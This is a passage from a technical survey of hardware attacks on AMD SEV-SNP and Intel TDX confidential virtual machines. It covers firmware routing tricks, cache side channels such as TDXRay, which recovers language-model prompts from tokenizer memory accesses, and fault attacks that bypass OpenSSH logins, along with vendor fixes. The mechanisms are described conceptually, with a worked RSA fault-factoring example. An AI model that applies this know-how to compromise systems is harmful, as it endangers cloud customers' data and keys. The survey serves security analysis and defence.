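RMP entries govern access to every page of memory, including the pages that hold the RMP. The table cannot protect anything until the secure processor has written it in step 5, so something else has to keep the main cores out while the secure processor works. *RMPocalypse* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2025) identifies this moment as the gap in AMD's design.

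AMD's firmware puts up a temporary barrier, but the main cores can still change part of the table during set-up. One well-placed write is enough, because an attacker who controls the entries for the RMP's own pages can then rewrite the rest. In a conference talk, Schlüter (2025) reported that the attack fails if the host keeps the relevant pages out of its caches, so he at first suspected that the caches and memory no longer matched. AMD reproduced the attack and attributed it to a race condition, in which the outcome depends on which of two processors acts first, according to the copy of its notice in *Security Center*, a list of security updates from the server maker MiTAC Computing.

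The attack's website, *RMPocalypse* (2025), lists every AMD generation that supports SEV-SNP (Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5) as vulnerable. AMD has released fixes. In February 2026, AMD (2026) disclosed another missing check in the same step, in a bulletin on flaws that its own staff and outside auditors had found.

### Fabricked: writes that never arrive

Fabricked doesn't need a hole in the barrier, because it changes where the secure processor's writes go.

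The chip allows a memory-routing rule and a device-routing rule to cover the same addresses. This overlap doesn't affect the main cores, because their requests are labeled "memory" or "device" and the network applies only the rules of that type. Schlüter and colleagues confirmed this by storing a known value in memory, adding a device rule that covered its address, and reading the value back unchanged.

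Requests from devices have no such label. The network tries the device rules first and uses the memory rules only if no device rule matches. The secure processor is attached to the network on the same side as the devices, and the network handles its requests the same way, even though AMD's source code marks them as meant for memory. Schlüter and colleagues could not tell whether this is a hardware bug or a deliberate design, or whether the marker gets lost on the way.

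Suppose that the RMP occupies addresses 5,000 to 5,999 and that the memory rule from step 1 sends all addresses up to 9,999 to the memory modules. The attacker adds a device rule that sends 5,000 to 5,999 to a part of the chip where no device responds. A main core's write to address 5,200 still reaches memory. When the secure processor writes to 5,200, the device rule matches first, so the network discards the write without an error.

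The attack combines this with the start-up order. The attacker's BIOS never requests the lock in step 3, so the device rules can still be changed. In step 4 the hypervisor fills the reserved memory with RMP entries of its choice, which is still allowed at that point, and then lays the device rule over them. When the secure processor writes its protective entries, they are all lost, and SEV-SNP starts as normal. The hypervisor then removes the device rule, which leaves in place the table it wrote, with the RMP's own pages open to it.

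The check in step 5 should detect the overlap but does not. The secure processor compares the RMP's location with the device ranges using a map that does not reflect the attacker's later change to the routing.

After taking control of the RMP, the researchers switched on debugging for a CVM that had already passed attestation. They did this by garbling the flag, which took an average of 1.97 tries and 1.59 milliseconds over 1,006 runs. The CVM cannot detect the failed tries. Replacing the launch measurement worked every time.

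All of this was done on one Zen 5 processor, an EPYC 9135, on a motherboard that accepts a modified BIOS. Many boards reject a BIOS that their manufacturer has not signed, which would stop a customer who rents the server. This signature check is much less of an obstacle to a large cloud company, because these companies often have their own motherboards and SEV-SNP does not use the check. A state that owns the servers is in the same position as the cloud company.

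AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) attributes the flaw to the secure processor's failure to verify the lock. Schlüter and colleagues agree that this was one of two causes, but say the lock alone is not enough, because a hostile BIOS could create the overlap first and then request the lock. They therefore want AMD either to have the secure processor rebuild its map once the lock is on, or to make the network send the secure processor's memory requests to memory regardless of the device rules.

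### BreakFAST: borrowing the secure processor's rank

The processor package also contains small AMD components, such as the power management controller. Each one appears at a range of addresses, as a device would. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde) showed that the hypervisor could move these ranges while the machine was running, because no step in the start-up sequence locked them.

After moving a component, the hypervisor can read its settings but can't change the important ones, because the chip ranks requests by privilege and the hypervisor has the lowest rank, 7. The secure processor has the highest rank, 0, so the attacker needs it to make the changes. Security researchers use the term "confused deputy" for a privileged program that an outsider can steer in this way.

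The attacker first launches their own CVM with debugging allowed, which is legitimate. Debugging lets the hypervisor ask the secure processor to copy data into that CVM's memory. The attacker then moves a component's address range on top of one of the CVM's pages and requests a copy to that page. The secure processor checks that the page is memory and that it belongs to this CVM. Both checks pass because the secure processor maps memory only once, at start-up, and does not update the map when a component moves. The network then delivers the data to the component instead, with rank 0.

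One of these components is a window onto the chip's separate control network, which carries the settings of nearly every part of the chip. The window covers one megabyte of a four-gigabyte address space, and the attacker can move it to any of 4,096 positions. Giersfeld and colleagues used it to switch off the RMP check on devices. After that, a consumer graphics card could read and write the protected memory of any CVM, including its context page.

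The attack worked on both Zen 4 and Zen 5 and does not depend on a doctored BIOS. The team turned on debugging in all 100,000 trials, taking 2.04 tries and 3.2 milliseconds on average, and also successfully replaced the measurement 100,000 times. They left most of the control network alone because some of its undocumented settings may control voltages, and a wrong value could damage the machine. AMD (2026) attributes BreakFAST to two missing locks and rates the worse one 8.5 out of 10 for severity because it might let an attacker run code on the secure processor itself, which the team did not demonstrate.

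### Staleus: old data from the cache

In Staleus, each of the secure processor's requests reaches the right address, but the contents it finds or leaves there are out of date.

A main core keeps its recent writes in a cache and copies them to memory later. When another part of the chip reads the same address, the memory system normally checks the caches first so that the read returns the latest version. Some devices may skip this check to save time. Schlüter and Shinde (2026), in *STALEUS*, found a setting that makes the secure processor skip it too. The hypervisor can change this setting at any time. AMD had not documented it for its server processors, but the researchers found a similar one in published Linux code for an AMD graphics chip that uses the same internal network.

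They used it to forge a context page:

1. The hypervisor runs a CVM with debugging allowed, saves a copy of its encrypted context page and shuts it down. It then launches the victim's CVM correctly, so that attestation succeeds.
2. It writes the saved copy to a page that it still owns. The data stays in the cache for the time being.
3. It hands the page to the secure processor to use as a new context page. The RMP now bars the hypervisor from writing there, but the write from the previous step has already happened.
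4. The secure processor, no longer looking in the caches, writes a fresh record straight to memory.
5. The cache later copies its contents to memory and overwrites the fresh record with the saved one.

The victim now has a second valid context page, on which debugging is allowed. The attacker replays old ciphertext, as in attacks that use an interposer, but does it entirely in software. Because the attacker replays a complete record at the address where it was first encrypted, the replay doesn't garble the data or depend on chance.

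The same setting can make a CVM lose data it has just written. In one demonstration, a CVM's operating system generated random numbers and wrote them to a program's buffer, but the hypervisor caused the write to be lost. The program was left with the buffer's old contents, which is dangerous if it uses them to make a cryptographic key. In another, the researchers put code of their choice into a running CVM.

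AMD and the researchers disagree about how hard this is to exploit. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* rates the severity at 4.0 out of 10, counts only a loss of integrity, and says that practical use depends on a race requiring precise timing. Schlüter and Shinde report that the debugging attack succeeds every time and gives the host full read access. Their account is more convincing for that attack, because the hypervisor prepares the page and decides when to call the secure processor, so it controls the timing. AMD's summary concentrates on the version in which a CVM loses its own recent writes, and there the host does have to interrupt the CVM at the right moment.

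### Mior: a graphics card that impersonates memory

Mior, which became public in November 2026, also targets the RMP entries of step 5. Fabricked sends those writes to an address where no device responds, so a secure processor that read its entries back would get meaningless data. The Mior team believes that the secure processor does read them back, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). The team therefore redirected the traffic to the memory of a graphics card it controlled, which stores what the secure processor writes and returns it when read.

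In the attack described in XCA's *Mior* (2026), the secure processor's checks pass and start-up finishes without errors, but part of the real RMP remains unwritten, including the entry that protects the table itself. The hypervisor can then rewrite the RMP's protections.

In all 1,000 attempts, the team switched on debugging for a CVM that had it disabled, then read and wrote the CVM's memory. In a second test, they copied a harmless CVM's measurement into a malicious one, so the malicious CVM's attestation reports described the harmless software. Both attacks worked with ciphertext hiding turned on.

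The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, plus a plug-in device such as a graphics card. The team's modified BIOS left the memory-routing settings unlocked. The Hacker News reports that the team regards Mior as a separate flaw from Fabricked, unaffected by the earlier fix. The thousand successes all came from one processor model, again the EPYC 9135, so they show that the method is reliable on that model but not how widely it applies. The team thinks Zen 3 and Zen 4 chips may also be vulnerable, but it had no machine of either generation with a BIOS it could change.

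More attacks of this kind are likely. Schlüter and Shinde counted about 8.6 million control-network settings on a Zen 5 chip that return a meaningful value to the hypervisor. Testing them is slow, because a bad access can crash the whole machine and a restart takes about five minutes. The network has 4,096 blocks of 2¹⁸ settings each. If every access caused a crash, one block would take

2¹⁸ × 5 minutes ≈ 2.5 years,

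and trying each of the 32 bits in every setting would take 80. While looking through a small part of the network by hand, they found four more settings with which a hypervisor can divert the secure processor's memory requests to devices. They got only time-outs from these, but suspect that someone who knew the chip better could build another attack like Fabricked.

### Which machines have the fixes

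AMD's bulletins broadly match the researchers' findings, with some differences in which generations they cover:

| Attack | Researchers confirmed it on | AMD lists fixes for | Minimum version for attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | Zen 5 | Zen 3, 4 and 5 | Given |
| BreakFAST | Zen 4 and 5 | Zen 3, 4 and 5 | Withdrawn in September 2026 |
| Staleus | Zen 4 and 5 | Zen 4 and 5 | None given |

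The summary of AMD's bulletin on Fabricked mentions "some Zen 5-based products", but its table lists updates for all three generations, so the owner of an older server should not rely on the summary. AMD lists Zen 3 under only the less serious of the two BreakFAST flaws. Staleus had no effect on the Zen 3 chip that the researchers tried, and AMD does not list Zen 3 for that attack.

For each processor generation, AMD put the fixes for these three attacks in one firmware package, which it gave to server makers in November or December 2025. Fixing Mior requires a newer package. The Hacker News reports that AMD dates its update for the secure processor's SEV firmware to 12 August 2026 and planned to send server makers the full platform firmware in December.

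AMD distributes these fixes as BIOS updates, which the host installs. A cloud customer or treaty verifier can only reject old firmware during attestation, and to do that they need to know which version number to require. AMD publishes that number for Fabricked. It published numbers for BreakFAST in May 2026 but removed them in September, and its bulletin for Staleus gives none. A client who requires the Fabricked minimum will probably get the other two fixes as well, since they came in the same package. But AMD does not say that the attestation report would reveal a machine without them, so a prover might be able to leave a known vulnerability unpatched without being detected.

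### What is known about Intel

Nobody has published an attack of this kind on Intel's TDX. Intel's threat model also treats the BIOS as hostile, and its chips, too, have an internal network that must be configured. Intel relies on signed modules and microcode that run on the main cores to check that the BIOS has set up the machine correctly.

Schlüter and colleagues wanted to study both Intel and AMD, but they ran no experiments on Intel because its checking mechanism is proprietary and they could find no information about how its chips route memory. AMD was easier to investigate because it had published the secure processor's firmware for one generation and much of its start-up code. The researchers used that material for Fabricked, BreakFAST and Staleus. AMD's longer list of known flaws is therefore partly a result of its openness and of one university group's decision to study the company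 it could investigate.

Some evidence favours Intel. Google's Project Zero considered a malicious BIOS in its review and found no weakness, although the reviewers complained about the lack of specifications and source code. According to XCA's *Staleus* (2026), the attack does not apply to TDX because Intel does not base its protections on a separate secure processor. TDX therefore lacks the component that four of these attacks misdirect, but this doesn't show that Intel's own check covers every setting that matters.

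Giersfeld and colleagues also note that Intel chips resemble AMD's in some ways. They contain a separate management processor with access to many internal buses, and their control networks are much like AMD's. Earlier researchers found an undocumented instruction on several Intel processors that gives highly privileged access to those networks. It is unknown whether any of this could undermine TDX.

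Outside researchers cannot examine how Intel's chips check the BIOS's work, so they would publish no attacks on this mechanism even if it were flawed. The lack of published attacks is therefore weak evidence that Intel's start-up is safe, and Google's review adds only a little. Until Intel lets outsiders examine the mechanism, a verifier choosing between the two makes would have poor grounds for preferring Intel on this point.

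## Leaks and faults while a protected program runs

A CVM that has started correctly still shares a processor and its caches with the host, which decides when the CVM runs and which physical memory it uses. Researchers have used this to build attacks that require no physical access to the hardware. The host can infer the CVM's secrets by only watching it, or cause a small fault that changes what the protected program does. These attacks affect Intel as well as AMD, since anyone who owns a TDX server can measure how a running CVM behaves, even without Intel's internal documents.

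### What the host can observe

If the host blocks a page of memory, the CVM stops with a page fault when it touches that page, and the host learns which page it was. Suppose a program runs code on page A when a bit of its secret key is 0 and code on page B when the bit is 1. A host that blocks both pages and releases them one at a time might see the sequence A, B, A and learn that three bits of the key are 0, 1, 0.

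Caches reveal finer detail because they hold data in lines of 64 bytes. A memory access is faster when its line is in the cache, so a host can time its own accesses to work out which of the 64 lines in a 4-kilobyte page the program used.

Processors also have performance counters, which count events such as branches and cache misses to help programmers tune their code. If the host reads these counters before and after a CVM runs, the difference reveals something about the instructions the CVM executed.

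All of these signals become sharper if the host can interrupt the CVM after every instruction and take a reading. Wilke, Sieck and Eisenbarth, in *TDXdown*, describe this technique, called single-stepping, as the most powerful kind of side-channel attack on TEEs. On AMD's SEV-SNP, attackers can single-step with a published tool, SEV-Step. Intel tried to prevent single-stepping on TDX. When the TDX module detects that interrupts are arriving too quickly, it lets the CVM run a random number of further instructions before the host regains control.

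Wilke and colleagues defeated the first version of this defence by slowing the processor down, so that a single instruction took long enough to look normal. Intel then switched from measuring time to counting instructions. In *TDXploit* (Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues, 2025), the attacker runs a second CVM on the same core to recover the state of the random number generator. The attacker can then predict how many instructions the defence will let through, and steps through the victim with over 99.99% accuracy, which is better than without the defence. But each step takes about 3.7 milliseconds, so a million instructions would take about an hour, and a program with a time limit would detect the delay. Intel has announced plans for a fix.

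### Keys from counters and ciphertext

CounterSEVeillance, which Gast, Weissteiner and colleagues at Graz University of Technology published in 2025, combines single-stepping with performance counters. The team found 228 counter events that a hypervisor could read while an SEV-SNP guest was running. They compared the counts with the program's code to work out which way each branch had gone. When a branch depends on a secret, its direction reveals part of that secret.

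On a fully patched machine, the team recovered a complete 4,096-bit RSA key from one signature by Mbed TLS, a cryptographic library, in under eight minutes. They also attacked a program that checks six-digit login codes and found the right code in 31.1 guesses on average, compared with about 500,000 for blind guessing. The attack requires knowledge of the victim program's code, and that code must branch on secrets. In response, AMD pointed to Zen 5, which can give each guest its own virtual counters that the hypervisor cannot monitor in this way. Earlier generations lack this feature.

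AMD has accepted less responsibility for other leaks. AMD says in its *SNPeek* bulletin that a toolkit that uses machine learning to find leaks on SEV-SNP relies on techniques that were already known. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* places attacks that use cache and memory-bandwidth controls outside the threat model. The PowerHooK attack recovers bytes of an AES key from power readings that software can request. AMD calls it a new way to exploit known vulnerabilities and says SEV-SNP has a supported setting that addresses it.

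The memory encryption can also leak because it is deterministic. On SEV-SNP chips before Zen 5, the hypervisor can use ordinary software instead of an interposer to read the ciphertext and build a dictionary. In CipherLeaks (2021), Li, Zhang and colleagues watched the encrypted area where the processor saves a guest's registers whenever the guest pauses. They recovered RSA and ECDSA keys from OpenSSL, even though its programmers had written that code so that its timing and memory accesses didn't depend on the key.

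AMD added randomness to the register area. A 2022 follow-up study by Li, Wilke and colleagues found the same leak in every other part of guest memory, including the stack, where programs keep temporary values. Model data can leak this way too. In HyperTheft (2024), Yuan and colleagues used ciphertext patterns from a protected neural network to generate weights that performed a similar task. These weights imitate the model but are not an exact copy, and nobody has shown this attack on a large language model.

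AMD's more complete remedy is ciphertext hiding, an optional feature of Zen 5. When it is on, a hypervisor that reads a guest's private memory gets a fixed value instead of the ciphertext. Customers can require it in the launch policy, a list of settings that the secure processor enforces and the attestation report includes. TDX has always returned fixed values to the host. Neither protection hides when a program uses its memory, which a 2026 attack on TDX exploited.

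### TDXRay: reading prompts from memory accesses

In *TDXRay* (2026), Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues from the University of California San Diego, CISPA in Germany and Google recovered the text that users sent to a language model inside a TDX virtual machine. An attacker who controls the hypervisor can do this without physical access to the hardware or a bug in the victim's program.

TDX does not let the hypervisor edit a CVM's page tables directly, but the hypervisor can send requests to the TDX module to block or unblock a range of pages. It needs this ability to move memory and migrate running machines. The researchers used these requests to trace which pages the CVM accessed.

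To see which individual cache lines the CVM has used, the host tries to read the CVM's memory. It gets only zeros, but the processor first has to remove any copy of the line that the CVM has in the cache, which takes time. On the tested Xeons, an access took about 350 clock cycles if the CVM had not used the line. On one model, it took over 150 cycles more if the CVM had read the line, and longer still if the CVM had written to it. The host can also detect the conflict with the CVM's use of the line through performance counters or transactions, a processor feature that cancels a group of memory accesses if something interferes. The transaction method needs no precise timing, and in a standard test on an old version of AES it succeeded every time, in 89 milliseconds on average.

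#### From memory accesses to words

Before a language model processes a prompt, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a number for each one in a large table. Each token has its own place in the table, so anyone who sees which place the program reads can tell which token it looked up. Tokenizers normally run on the main processor even when a GPU runs the model.

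The attack has three stages:

1. The attacker finds out where the table is. They study the program to see how it lays out the table, then send it prompts of their own. One prompt repeats a chosen token about 10 times, another repeats it about 20 times, and a third uses a different token. The page that holds the chosen token gets twice as many accesses in the second prompt and none in the third.
2. The attacker waits for a victim's prompt and records the accesses to the table.
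3. The attacker turns the accesses back into text. A tokenizer tries many fragments before it settles on the final tokens, so the text contains extra pieces. The researchers had a small commercial language model pick out the original prompt.

For Meta's Llama 3.2, the table has 128,256 tokens on 2,175 pages. Finding each page took about 10 seconds, or six hours in total. The attacker has to do this only once, because the layout stays the same until the program restarts. After that, one look at each prompt is enough. The team tested 500 short questions on Llama 3.2 and on Google's Gemma 3:

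| | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity to the original prompt | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered perfectly, out of 500 | 287 | 316 |
| Average time to tokenize while under attack | 62 ms | 346 ms |
| Complete card details recovered from invented profiles | 79.2% | 93.6% |

The similarity score is 1 − e/n, where e is the number of single-character edits needed to turn the recovered text into the original and n is the length of the longer of the two. The last row comes from a separate test with 500 invented user profiles. A user would hardly notice the delay.

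These results come from favourable conditions. The victim was llama.cpp, a popular open-source program, running on a CVM with one processor core and handling prompts sent by the researchers. A busy service that tokenizes many prompts at once would probably produce a messier trace, but the team did not test one. Restarting the tokenizer every hour would also make the six-hour search useless, although the researchers describe faster ways to search. The two models were small, with about a billion parameters each, but this is less of a limitation because the attack targets the tokenizer. A much larger model with the same vocabulary would leak in the same way. The attacker needs to know only the vocabulary, so encrypting or fine-tuning the model's weights does not prevent the attack.

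### Can AI software hide its memory accesses?

Intel replied in April 2026 that software inside the TEE can mitigate this type of attack if developers follow the company's guidance on side channels. A program that follows this guidance makes the same memory accesses whatever the secret is.

For the tokenizer, Intel's answer works fairly well. Hornetz and colleagues replaced the ordinary table with a data-oblivious one, whose access pattern looks the same for every lookup. Lookups became 52 to 369 times slower but still took only microseconds. At five microseconds each, 10,000 lookups would take a twentieth of a second, much less than a large model usually needs to answer. The oblivious table works best with short entries, and limiting them to 32 bytes excluded 3,976 of Llama's tokens. Those tokens made up only 0.0018% of a test text of more than 100 million tokens. The researchers measured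 the table on its own, without building a complete tokenizer, and they expect long prompts to need more efficient methods.

Much of the arithmetic in a language model is also safe from this kind of observation. When a program multiplies by a matrix of weights, it normally reads the whole matrix in the same order for every prompt, so the memory trace reveals little about the prompt and nothing about the values of the weights.

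Other steps are harder to protect. After tokenizing, the model fetches a row of numbers for each token from another table, so the choice of row reveals the token again. Hornetz and colleagues cite an attack by Gao and colleagues that exploits this step on ordinary computers. The simplest defence is to read the entire table for every token. In the smallest Llama 3.2 model, the table has 128,256 rows of 2,048 numbers, or about 525 megabytes at two bytes per number. Oblivious data structures can reduce the amount of data read, but developers have to build them into the software.

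Many large models also save work by sending each token through only a few of their parts, called experts, which are chosen based on the text. To hide the choice, a model that uses 8 of its 256 experts for each token would have to run all 256, which is 32 times as much work for that part of the model. If these steps run on a GPU, the methods in TDXRay do not apply to them, and their secrecy depends on how well the GPU resists side-channel attacks.

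The rest of an AI service also handles text in ordinary ways when it parses requests, reuses work from earlier prompts, filters content and turns the model's output back into words. Hornetz and colleagues say their attack could be extended to the model's responses. Cryptographers can protect a key by carefully rewriting a small library, but in an AI service the entire conversation is secret and nearly every piece of software handles it. Intel's advice is therefore realistic for the tokenizer and a few other exposed components, but not for the whole software stack. A provider that has hardened only its tokenizer cannot promise that the host learns nothing about users' prompts.

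To make the developers' job easier, Hornetz and colleagues suggest that Intel let a CVM forbid the host from blocking its pages, since many CVMs never need to move. They also suggest changing the cache so that the host's accesses no longer displace the CVM's data, which would require new hardware. In the meantime, a CVM can monitor its own performance counters for unusual numbers of page faults and cache misses. The researchers told Anthropic, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI about the attack in November 2025.

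### Reading data the processor should have discarded

Careful programming does not help when a processor flaw exposes the data itself. To save time, processors start work before confirming that the result is needed and that the program has permission to see the data. If either check fails, the processor discards the result, but the work can still leave traces in the cache or change how long other instructions take. Transient execution attacks recover data from these effects.

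Foreshadow, published in 2018, applied this method to Intel's SGX. Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues used their control of the operating system to mark an enclave's page as absent from memory. An access to that page should fail, but the affected chips briefly used any unencrypted data the nearest cache held for that address before reporting the failure. The attackers could also make the processor load an enclave's pages into that cache without running the enclave. They extracted the attestation keys from the enclave that Intel had written to sign reports.

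Intel released microcode, an update to the processor's internal instructions, that clears the cache when an enclave stops. It also renewed the keys of patched machines and corrected the flaw in later chips. In 2025 researchers revived the flaw in an attack called L1TF Reloaded, which lets a cloud tenant read memory beyond its own virtual machine. According to The Hacker News (2025), Google paid the team $151,515 and fixed the affected machines, while Amazon said its customers' data was safe. The attack targeted ordinary cloud servers, not TEEs, but it shows how long an incomplete fix can leave older chips exposed.

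#### SKYFALL

SKYFALL, which researchers at ETH Zurich and Google published in November 2026, is an attack of this type on SEV-SNP. It exploits the way AMD's processors search their fastest cache. Each piece of data can sit in one of several slots, and the processor guesses the slot from a micro-tag, a short hash of the address. If two addresses have the same micro-tag, the processor may briefly use data from the wrong slot before it compares the full addresses, and the timing of nearby instructions can reveal that data.

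In July 2025, AMD disclosed a group of such flaws, called Transient Scheduler Attacks, and released mitigations. The attacks known at the time exploited only micro-tags computed from virtual addresses, which ordinary programs use. According to the *SKYFALL* website, the processor also computes micro-tags for physical addresses and for its own internal memory. An attacker can therefore pick a virtual address whose micro-tag matches that of data no software should be able to reach.

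To get a CVM's secrets into the cache, the hypervisor deliberately tries to run the CVM in a way that will fail. The processor loads part of the CVM's saved registers before it detects the problem, and it skips the usual cleanup. The hypervisor then reads what is left. Because this exposes the register values directly, code that hides its memory accesses is still vulnerable.

The team recovered register values and a disk-encryption key from a test CVM. To get the key, they altered the CVM's kernel, the core of its operating system, so that it paused while the key was in the registers. A real attacker could not alter the kernel without changing the measurement. The researchers say an attacker could instead use SEV-Step to advance the CVM to the right moment, which is plausible because others have used the tool this way. But the disk-key test shows only that the key leaks once the timing is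 right. The Hacker News reports that the attack can also read a CVM's memory, though to a much more limited extent. SKYFALL therefore threatens keys and other short secrets that pass through registers, but there is no evidence that it could copy a model's weights.

The same method exposed decrypted microcode updates, which AMD distributes encrypted, and memory belonging to System Management Mode, a highly privileged mode that firmware uses. AMD lists corrected microcode dated 12 August 2026. It planned to give server makers the matching platform firmware in November and to provide fixes for embedded chips later.

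### Changing what a program does

A host that can disturb a CVM at the right moment can attack it without reading its secrets. Changing one value before the program makes a decision may be enough.

Heckler, published in 2024 by Schlüter, Sridhara and colleagues at ETH Zurich, uses interrupts, which are signals that make a processor pause its current work and run a special routine, for example when a network packet arrives. Hypervisors have to deliver interrupts to their guests. Programmers originally wrote the operating system in a CVM for a trusted machine, on the assumption that certain interrupts could come only from its own programs. Heckler broke that assumption on both SEV-SNP and TDX.

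One of the team's targets was OpenSSH, a program that lets people log in to a computer remotely. In simplified form, the attack goes like this:

1. The attacker tries to log in with a wrong password.
2. The function that checks the password puts its answer in a register. Zero means that the password is wrong, and any other number means that it is right. The register now holds 0.
3. The hypervisor has followed the program's progress through page faults. Before the program reads the answer, the hypervisor sends interrupt number 128.
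4. Linux reserves this number for older programs that want a service from the kernel. It assumes that OpenSSH has made such a request, carries it out, and puts a result code in the same register.
5. The result code is not zero. OpenSSH reads it as the answer to the password check and lets the attacker in.

The password-checking code worked correctly, and the memory encryption and the measurement remained intact. But the attacker has full use of an account on a machine that still passes attestation.

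WeSee, another attack from the same group in 2024, misuses a signal that AMD created for SEV. The signal is meant for instructions that need the hypervisor's help. When it arrives, the CVM's kernel copies certain register values into memory that both sides can read, and later copies the hypervisor's answer back. By sending the signal when the CVM had not asked for help, the researchers made the kernel leak or accept values of their choice. They stole the encryption keys for a web server's connections, disabled a firewall and gained full control of the system. The Linux kernel now checks that these signals are genuine.

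#### Lost writes and a shifted stack

CacheWarp and StackWarp cause errors in the processor itself, so a carefully written operating system cannot prevent them. Zhang, Gerlach and colleagues disclosed CacheWarp in 2023. The hypervisor uses an old processor instruction that empties the cache without saving its contents. Any value that a CVM has written but that has not yet reached memory is lost, and the program continues with the old one. The effect resembles that of the DDRop interposer, but CacheWarp needs only software. The team used it to log in without a password and to gain administrator rights. AMD fixed the flaw with microcode on Zen 3. It offered no fix for the two older generations, for which it had never promised that SEV would protect a program's integrity.

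StackWarp followed in January 2026. Programs keep temporary values on the stack, along with the addresses they return to after finishing a task. A register called the stack pointer marks the current position, and AMD's processors save time by updating it with a special circuit, the stack engine. Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues found in *StackWarp* that a hypervisor can use an undocumented setting to disturb the stack engine and shift a CVM's stack pointer. A program in the CVM then reads the wrong value or returns to the wrong place in its code.

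AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* attributes the problem to inadequate access controls on that setting. The attack requires simultaneous multithreading, in which one core runs two threads at once, with the CVM on one and the attacker on the other. A customer can prevent the attack with a launch policy that forbids multithreading, but this reduces performance. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the flaw affects every generation from Zen 1 to Zen 5. The researchers bypassed password checks in OpenSSH and in sudo, the program that grants administrator rights on Linux. They also recovered a 2,048-bit RSA key from a single faulty signature.

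One faulty signature can be enough because of a shortcut that many RSA programs use. The public key contains a number *n*, which is the product of two secret primes, *p* and *q*. To sign a message *m*, the program computes one half of the signature with *p* and the other with *q*, then combines them. If a fault spoils only the half for *q*, the faulty signature *s*′ is still correct with respect to *p*. With the public exponent *e*, anyone can then compute

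*p* = gcd( (*s*′)ᵉ − *m*, *n* )

where gcd is the greatest common divisor. With tiny numbers, take *n* = 55 = 5 × 11, *e* = 3 and *m* = 2. The correct signature is 18. A fault in the half for 11 might produce 8. Then 8³ − 2 = 510, and the greatest common divisor of 510 and 55 is 5, one of the secret primes. Dividing 55 by 5 gives the other, and the two primes reveal the private key. Programs can guard against this by checking each signature before they release it.

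### Which of these problems a patch can solve

The remedies differ in who has to apply them:

| Attack | Remedy | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow | Microcode, later new chips | Host |
| CacheWarp | Microcode on Zen 3 | Host |
| StackWarp | AMD's processor update | Host |
| SKYFALL | Microcode and platform firmware | Host |
| Heckler, WeSee | Corrected Linux kernel | Customer |
| CounterSEVeillance | Virtual counters on Zen 5 | Host and customer |
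| Software-visible ciphertext | Ciphertext hiding on Zen 5 | Host and customer |
| TDXRay | Rewritten applications | Customer |

The flaws in the first four rows are mistakes in particular processors, which vendors can correct. A remote party can check for most of these corrections because attestation reports include the microcode version. For Heckler and WeSee, the launch measurement shows whether the CVM has a corrected kernel, if it covers the kernel.

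Customers can't rule out TDXRay by requiring a particular version, because it exploits the normal behaviour of a shared cache, which vendors don't promise to protect against. A customer would have to review the application's code to know how much it leaks, and repeat the review whenever the code or the compiler changed. New chips can still remove leaks that were inherent in older ones. Hypervisors could read SEV-SNP's ciphertext and counters for years, until AMD removed both leaks on Zen 5. The cache change that Hornetz and colleagues suggest could do the same for cache leaks, though not on servers already in use.

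## How signing keys are protected, stolen and replaced

An attacker who breaks into one TEE gets the data on that machine. A stolen attestation key does more damage because its holder can use a computer with no TEE to sign reports for software that never ran. TEE.fail demonstrated this. Researchers have obtained such keys by observing memory traffic, exploiting processor bugs and firmware flaws, and causing brief drops in voltage. Vendors can replace some stolen keys, but not those that depend on a secret built into the chip.

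### What a thief can do with one key

Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues (2022), in *SoK: SGX.Fail*, used a stolen attestation key to attack PowerDVD, a program that plays encrypted Blu-ray discs and uses SGX to hide the disc keys from the computer's owner. They extracted the attestation key from an outdated Intel processor with the Foreshadow attack, then ran PowerDVD's enclave in their own emulator, which also works on AMD, Arm and Apple processors. The server that distributes disc keys could not distinguish the emulator from a real enclave and sent the keys.

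A stolen key can also harm customers whose own machines are sound. Cloud companies move running virtual machines between servers, and under AMD's first version of SEV, the old server checked the new one's certificate before sending the virtual machine's memory. Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019), in *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, pointed out that an attacker with a key from any SEV chip could pose as the new server and decrypt that memory. The attack works even if the old server has no flaw, as long as the virtual machine's policy permits migration.

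The damage from a stolen key depends on which chips the verifier accepts. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 AMD processors. If the verifier accepts any chip that AMD has certified, an attacker can buy one second-hand processor, extract its key and fake reports from all 10,000 machines. A verifier that accepts only the 10,000 listed chip identities would reject reports signed with that key. The attacker would have to steal a key from a listed chip, and could then fake reports only from that chip. The list helps less when the attacker owns the listed chips and can work on them undisturbed.

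AMD's ordinary certificates make such a list possible because each one contains the chip's hardware identity, according to AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025). Intel's older SGX attestation hid the identity by using group signatures, which prove that a genuine chip signed without revealing which one. AMD also offers cloud companies an alternative attestation key that is not unique to a chip. AMD derives this key from a secret it keeps for each cloud company, according to *AMD SEV PKI*, documentation from the software company enclaive. The secure processor receives the alternative key through a channel that the chip's own key protects, so the alternative is no safer than the chip's own key.

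### A new key for every version

Before SEV-SNP, each AMD chip kept the same attestation key for its lifetime. Buhren, Werling and Seifert extracted this key from three first-generation EPYC processors by loading old, vulnerable firmware that still carried a valid AMD signature. Updating the firmware afterwards did not help, because the key stayed the same and an attacker who had it could claim to be running any firmware version. The researchers proposed making the key depend on the firmware version, and AMD adopted a similar idea for SEV-SNP.

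The new design starts from a root secret, which the manufacturer stores in the chip's fuses, tiny links that can be blown once and never restored. Firmware versions run from 0 to 255. The secret for version *v* is

*s*(*v*) = *H*^(255−*v*)(root)

where *H* is the SHA-384 hash function and the exponent is the number of times the chip applies it. For version 10 the chip hashes the root 245 times, and for version 7 it does so 248 times. Anyone who has the version 10 secret can hash it three more times and get the version 7 secret. Going the other way would mean undoing three hashes, which is practically impossible. Version 255 is the root itself, hashed zero times, so whoever has the root can compute the secret for every version.

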